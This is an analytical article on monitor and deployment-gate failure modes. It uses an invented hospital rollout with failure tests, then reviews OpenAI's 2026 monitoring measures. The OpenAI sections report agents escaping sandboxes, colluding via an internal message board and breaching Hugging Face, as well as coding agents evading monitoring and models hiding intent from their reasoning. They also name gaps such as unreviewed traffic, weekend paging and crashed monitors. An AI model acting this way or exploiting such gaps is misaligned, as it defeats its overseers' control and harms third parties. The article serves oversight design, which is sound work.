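| Argo Rollouts | A result that misses the written conditions | Abort, or pause if inconclusive | Success and failure conditions | The latest ten measurements |
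| AWS's SageMaker guardrails | An alarm goes off | Roll back, but continue if there are no alarms | Each alarm's `TreatMissingData` | Without an alarm, an apparently successful rollout |
| Microsoft's Azure filter | The filter is down or too slow | Send the answer unfiltered | None described | `content_filter_error` in the response |
| LiteLLM with Vigil Guard | LiteLLM can't reach the filter | Block the request | `unreachable_fallback` | An error for the user |
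| Mend's library | A check crashes or has a bad configuration | Let the request continue | `raise_guardrail_errors` | `execution_failed=True` in the result |

The second column matters as much as the third, since a tool can fail closed for one kind of failure and open for another. According to its setup guide, Fiddler's filter for LiteLLM blocks requests by default if LiteLLM can't reach Fiddler's server, but lets them through if the server responds and one of its internal checks times out. An engineer who unplugged the server would see a block and might conclude that the filter always fails closed.

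The definition can also be too wide. NeuralTrust warns that the fail-open setting for another LiteLLM filter covers every unsuccessful response, including codes 401 and 403 (access refused) and 429 (too many requests). An expired login would then let every request through, and an attacker might achieve the same by sending enough requests to exhaust the limit. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* describes a safer setup for a Palo Alto Networks filter, in which the operator may choose to fail open during an outage but configuration errors always block requests.

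Defaults also change between versions. Acteon's *LLM Guardrails* describes a gateway that let actions through when its AI judge failed, up to version 0.1.x, but now blocks them. Anyone who relied on the old default must now set it explicitly. The change could stop a service whose operators upgraded without testing.

Acteon counts errors separately from refusals and recommends alerting on errors first, because an attacker who forces the judge to time out produces no refusals. Its suggested alert goes off above 0.1 errors a second. If the hospital checked each X-ray in this way, it would make 100 checks an hour, or 0.028 a second, so the alert would not go off even if every check failed. The hospital should instead alert on the share of checks that fail.

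### Six tests

The hospital can't find all these combinations by reading the settings, so it has to cause each failure and record what the gate does. The table gives the expected decisions under the specimen approval. A new version on hold keeps its current share of X-rays, and a flag on the running version starts its time limit.

| Test | What the engineers do | Status the gate should record | New version | Running version |
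|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the monitor | Shut it down just after the 9 a.m. report | Unreachable at 11 a.m. | Hold | Flag |
| Delay one report | Deliver it 30 minutes late | Normal | Hold until it arrives | No change |
| Delay the images | Send reports on time about images three hours old | Stale | Hold | Flag |
| Feed it nothing | Point the monitor at an empty folder | Insufficient data | Hold | Flag |
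| Return malformed output | Send NaN, an empty reply, half a report and a wrong version number | Unreachable each time | Hold | Flag |
| Cut the alert channel | Block the usual messages and send a test alert | Normal, with an unacknowledged alert | Hold | Flag by the backup route |
| Launch a version with no monitor | Submit a copy of the current version under a new number | Unreachable for that version | Block before the 5% stage | No change |

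The delay test has two rows because a late report and late images are different failures. A report half an hour late stays within the running model's limit of two missed reports but breaks the one-hour rule for releases.

"Normal" in the sixth row is correct because the monitor is still working. But under the approval, alerts that reach nobody also count as a failure. The engineers should cut the channel between the gate and the people on duty, then confirm that a phone call or another separate route reaches them.

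In the last test, engineers should try to deploy a copy of the current version by every route through which a version could reach radiologists. The copy should be identical to the current version so that no harm is done if a gate wrongly lets it through. Every route needs testing because a gate may work on the usual route and be absent from another. For example, LiteLLM's *Guardrails on Pass-Through Endpoints* says that guardrails are off by default on routes that pass requests straight to a model supplier.

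The stop test needs a variant in which the monitor works but the gate can't read its status. Engineers can create this by removing the gate's permission to read alarms. In CodeDeploy, this also tests the `ignorePollAlarmFailure` setting, which isn't tested by stopping the monitor. The result should again be "unreachable", with the new version held and the running one flagged.

The tests also need two controls. A valid normal result, based on enough images and the right version, must let a rollout continue, because a gate that always blocks would otherwise pass most of the tests. A real drift result must stop the rollout. Acteon supplies one substitute judge that always fails and another that always allows, so users can test both responses without breaking the real judge. The hospital should check afterwards that neither substitute is still connected.

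### How to run the tests safely

Most tests can run on a copy of the gate with stored X-rays. On the live system, engineers can leave the monitor running and alter only the report that the gate receives. They read the real report, so the model is still monitored during the test.

Stopping the live monitor tests the whole chain better, but it uses up some of the seven unmonitored days allowed in any 90. If engineers stop the monitor at 9 a.m. and restart it at 11, the monitor takes another ten hours to produce five separate normal batches, so each test uses about half a day of the allowance. Weekly tests would use 6.4 of the seven days. One test a quarter would use half a day and have an expected harm of 0.025.

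For every test, the engineers should record when the failure occurred, when the status changed, the gate's decision and who received the alert. They shouldn't rely on the deployment tool to keep these records. Argo, for instance, keeps only the latest ten measurements by default, which would cover about ten hours at one measurement an hour.

### How often to repeat them

How often the gate is tested should depend on how quickly an undetected fault does harm. Suppose a wrong setting makes the gate record a failed monitor as normal. With the hospital's estimates and no review, the expected harm is 0.1 after one day, 4.9 after a week and 90 after 30 days, compared with a budget of 2 for one outage. Monthly tests alone would therefore be far too infrequent.

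| Test | How often |
|---|---|
| Altered and unaltered X-rays through the live monitor | Every day |
| All six tests, the permission test and both controls, on the copy | Every week, and after any change to the monitor, gate or alert route |
| A test alert to the people on duty | Every week, at a different hour each time |
| A launch with no monitor, on the live gate | Before each rollout |
| A real stop of the live monitor | Every quarter |

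The daily run of altered X-rays can reveal a dead monitor even if the gate has recorded it as normal, because a dead monitor won't detect the changes. A person or a separate program should check the result of each run, since the faulty gate might record that as normal too.

The weekly run is necessary even if the hospital has changed nothing, because a cloud supplier may update its service on its own schedule. The copy must have the same settings as the live gate. Otherwise, the copy could pass every test while the live gate still had "Ignore alarm configuration" switched on. A program can compare the two sets of settings before each run.

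If the gate makes a wrong decision in any test, the hospital should treat this as a monitor failure and hold new versions until the engineers have corrected the setting and repeated all the tests. The engineers should also review every rollout since the last successful test, because the same fault may have caused the gate to permit a version it should have blocked.

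## Monitoring as a condition for running models at OpenAI

The hospital is invented, so it can't show how such rules work in practice. OpenAI published a lot in 2026 about how it monitors its own models, most of it after one serious incident. Its monitors check for misalignment, which is behaviour the company doesn't intend, such as deception or unauthorised access. They compare an agent's conduct with what it is allowed to do, rather than with its past conduct.

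### July 2026: evaluations without a monitor

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Instead they left messages for one another on an internal server, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its misalignment monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

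In July, nothing required a monitor to be running before an evaluation could start, so nobody expected a result from one. A heartbeat could have revealed an outage, but not this gap. OpenAI had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Of the hospital's six tests, only the attempt to launch a version with no monitor would have exposed the missing requirement.

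OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. That goal justifies removing a filter that would stop the behaviour under test, but it is a poor reason to go without a monitor that only observes.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour through its current monitors. In the replay, the monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, NDTV Profit reported. Nobody has published an independent validation of this result, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site. During the investigation, OpenAI had also used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the replayed monitors included those improvements, the result is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar attack.

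An earlier alert might not have been enough. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool detected suspicious network activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the internal server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. Another team had already seen an agent using both the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A rule that required a monitor but left the response to the on-call staff could have had the same result.

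### Monitoring becomes a requirement

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI made monitoring a condition for much of its research. The condition covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for success) when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the July breach. For Astra, a stronger model that had not yet been released, the condition covers all use with tools.

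OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it secured its research systems and extended the monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The hospital's figures support the same response to a doubtful new version.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between workloads. A team short of computing power has a reason to leave the monitor out, so the requirement needs enforcement that the team doesn't control.

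According to Diario TI, by 29 October OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement-learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitored most workloads of models above GPT-5.5 Thinking and all internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent.

Such claims need checking, because a monitor can fail to review some of the work it covers. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested the version of the monitor that OpenAI used until 21 July. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored might have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI had earlier put the share outside the monitor's coverage at less than 0.1%, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported, but that figure doesn't include traffic that was covered and never reviewed. The hospital's comparison of image counts is meant to reveal this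 kind of gap. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses, but the two organisations did not assess the later changes.

A live case offers better evidence than the replay. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. We can't tell from one detected case how many the monitors missed, but it shows that an alert could now stop important work.

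### Alerts outside working hours

OpenAI's most severe alerts signal a likely breach of a critical security boundary and page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. By late October, urgent alerts usually reached people within 15 minutes where paging was on.

Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for every workload. Only frontier training can trigger a page at any hour. Most other traffic triggers pages only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched paging off for internal Codex traffic.

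An alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could therefore wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. The breach of Hugging Face ran from a Saturday to a Monday and began in evaluations. If evaluations count as "other traffic", an alert that weekend could have gone unanswered until the breach was nearly over.

Some critical alerts can already pause a workload automatically, according to NDTV Profit. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. On weekends, this would probably help more than cutting the alert time from 15 minutes to five.

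### A control service that fails closed

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a service that decides whether research jobs may continue to use a model. ETV Bharat's *Explained* (2026) sets out the process:

1. A research job registers with Control Room and receives an identifier.
2. The job attaches this identifier to every request for output from a model.
3. Before the software that runs the model answers a request, it checks whether Control Room still permits the job.
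4. If a person or a monitor has told Control Room to stop the job, the software refuses the request and the model produces no more output.

An alert may take 15 minutes to reach people, who then have another 30 to decide. A stop can need up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the system briefly stores permissions to cope with the number of requests. In total, the model could keep producing output for about 45 minutes after the first alert.

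Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers' own code is too varied and changes too often. This helps with the July problem because the check runs even if a new evaluation's code doesn't include it. OpenAI also continually looks for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

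If Control Room is down, the software rejects all requests until the service returns. OpenAI applied this fail-closed rule to frontier research first and planned to extend it to other research within days. The rule is reasonable because stopping an experiment mainly causes delay, whereas an unsupervised agent might break into another company's systems. OpenAI uses separate systems to take down models that serve customers, and stopping those models unnecessarily would do more harm.

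However, Control Room can be working when the misalignment monitor is not. According to the published descriptions, Control Room stops a job when it receives a stop instruction. A monitor that has crashed sends no instruction, so the job would keep its permission. Amazon's CodeDeploy very probably has the same weakness. OpenAI may have an internal rule for this case, but it doesn't appear to have published one. An obvious remedy would be for Control Room to renew a job's permission only if the monitor has recently sent a heartbeat for that job.

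Outsiders also can't judge how well the system works. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops followed false alerts.

### Safety cases for training and monitoring

If a job runs a model as an agent, Control Room accepts it only if it is linked to an approved safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

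In September OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing frontier training. *Safety Systems*, a list of OpenAI's research posts, describes the proposal as initial guidelines that cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. A model can do harm even before its release, as happened in July.

A safety case for a training run might depend on the claim that staff would stop an escaping agent before it reached anyone else's systems. The evidence could include tests of the sandbox, the share of traffic that the monitor reviews and the time people take to respond. If the monitor stops working, the argument no longer holds, even though the job is still linked to an approved safety case. The safety case therefore has to require the monitor to work throughout the job, with software checking that it does.

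Another plan, from October, comes closer to this. After incidents in which its coding agents left some work without effective monitoring, OpenAI said it would require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and automatically terminate any workload that falls short, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

The rule's effect depends on what "falls short" means. If it means only that a category has no approved safety case, the rule would have stopped the July evaluations, but it wouldn't stop a job whose monitor crashes halfway through. If it also covers a monitor that stops reporting, a brief network fault could end a long training run. Pausing the run instead of ending it would give nearly the same protection and preserve the work. OpenAI has twice paused training and resumed it later.

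Categories may also be too broad. The Codex traffic that might have gone unreviewed belonged to a category with a monitor, so the category's safety case could have looked sound while a tenth of the traffic went unreviewed. The check has to cover individual jobs as well as categories.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes during the research stage. Employees use them for practical work during internal deployment, and other people and organisations can use them during external deployment. This resembles the hospital's staged rollout, except that OpenAI's stages differ in what the model can access as well as in how many people it affects.

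OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. Losing the monitor then removes more of the protection than it would at other stages, which is another argument for blocking research models when the monitor fails.

### When a model becomes harder to monitor

Much of OpenAI's monitoring depends on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, cheating is easier to detect when the chain of thought includes "I will cheat on this test" than when it contains no sign of the plan.

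Diario TI reports that, according to OpenAI, advanced models including GPT-6 Astra have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. The absence of suspicious reasoning is therefore weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, though this greater control doesn't prove that Astra hides anything.

Falling monitorability is a gradual form of monitor failure. In an invented example, a monitor detects 80% of misconduct when the model writes down its intention and 30% when it doesn't. If the model writes down its intention in 90% of cases, the monitor detects 75% of all misconduct. If a newer model does so in only half of cases, detection falls to 55%. A heartbeat check would miss this loss because the monitor still runs, reviews all the traffic and reports on time. If each model committed 100 acts of misconduct, flags would drop from 75 to 55, and staff might conclude that the newer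 model behaves better.

OpenAI's design limits this risk in some ways. Some of its monitors inspect activity inside the model instead of its written reasoning, and investigators can compare an agent's account with network logs. But NDTV Profit reports that frontier training and internal Codex traffic skip those monitors and go straight to an AI reviewer, which reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Investigators check the network logs later, for cases the reviewer has flagged. If an agent's reasoning looks innocent and its actions are ambiguous, the reviewer may not flag the case for that check, although separate security tools might still detect it.

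Finding the loss requires testing the monitor on planted examples, like the hospital's altered X-rays, and the examples have to come from the new model. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. If the recordings came from an older model that wrote down its intentions, the monitor could get the same good score every month while becoming less able to detect misconduct by the current model. OpenAI says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, which is the right time to look for such a change. But the October post gave no detection rates, so outsiders can't calculate how much protection the monitors provide.

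If a model loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to continue the misconduct but leave it out of its reasoning, an effect OpenAI has observed. The company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training example triggers a misalignment monitor, and keeps the example in the training data. However, successful cheating may still earn its reward unless another part of the training penalises it. In one of the training runs behind the July model, OpenAI found that rewards had reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding systems.

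OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that evidence about one generation of models may not be sufficient for the next. An approval that depends on a monitor should therefore expire when a new model replaces the one engineers tested the monitor on, even if the monitor's software hasn't changed.

### Gaps in the published rules

OpenAI's published rules are much more detailed on what happens after an alert than on what happens when the monitor can't raise one.

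| Situation | What OpenAI has published | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor raises a critical alert | Staff should pause the work unless they can dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. | How often they meet the deadline |
| Control Room is down | The software refuses all requests. | Whether anyone may override this |
| The misalignment monitor is down | No explicit rule for an outage, though the October plan might cover it | Whether work stops, and after how long |
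| A team wants an exception | General rules on who approves safeguards | Who may waive monitoring, and for how long |
| Work resumes after a pause | Each workload must meet the new security requirements. | Which tests the monitor itself must pass |

The 30-minute limit starts when responders receive an alert, so it doesn't restrict how long a model can run unmonitored. If the monitor has stopped, the limit never starts. A team could meet it every time and still run a model for a week without a monitor.

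The closest published rule on exceptions is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The final decision therefore rests with people who are also responsible for the company's release dates, a conflict of interest that the hospital's clause is meant to avoid. After the July incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

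Outside assessors may fill some of these gaps. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to work against its developers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the assessors' access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. The assessors could make their reports more useful by stopping a monitor during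 a run and publishing how long the run continued.
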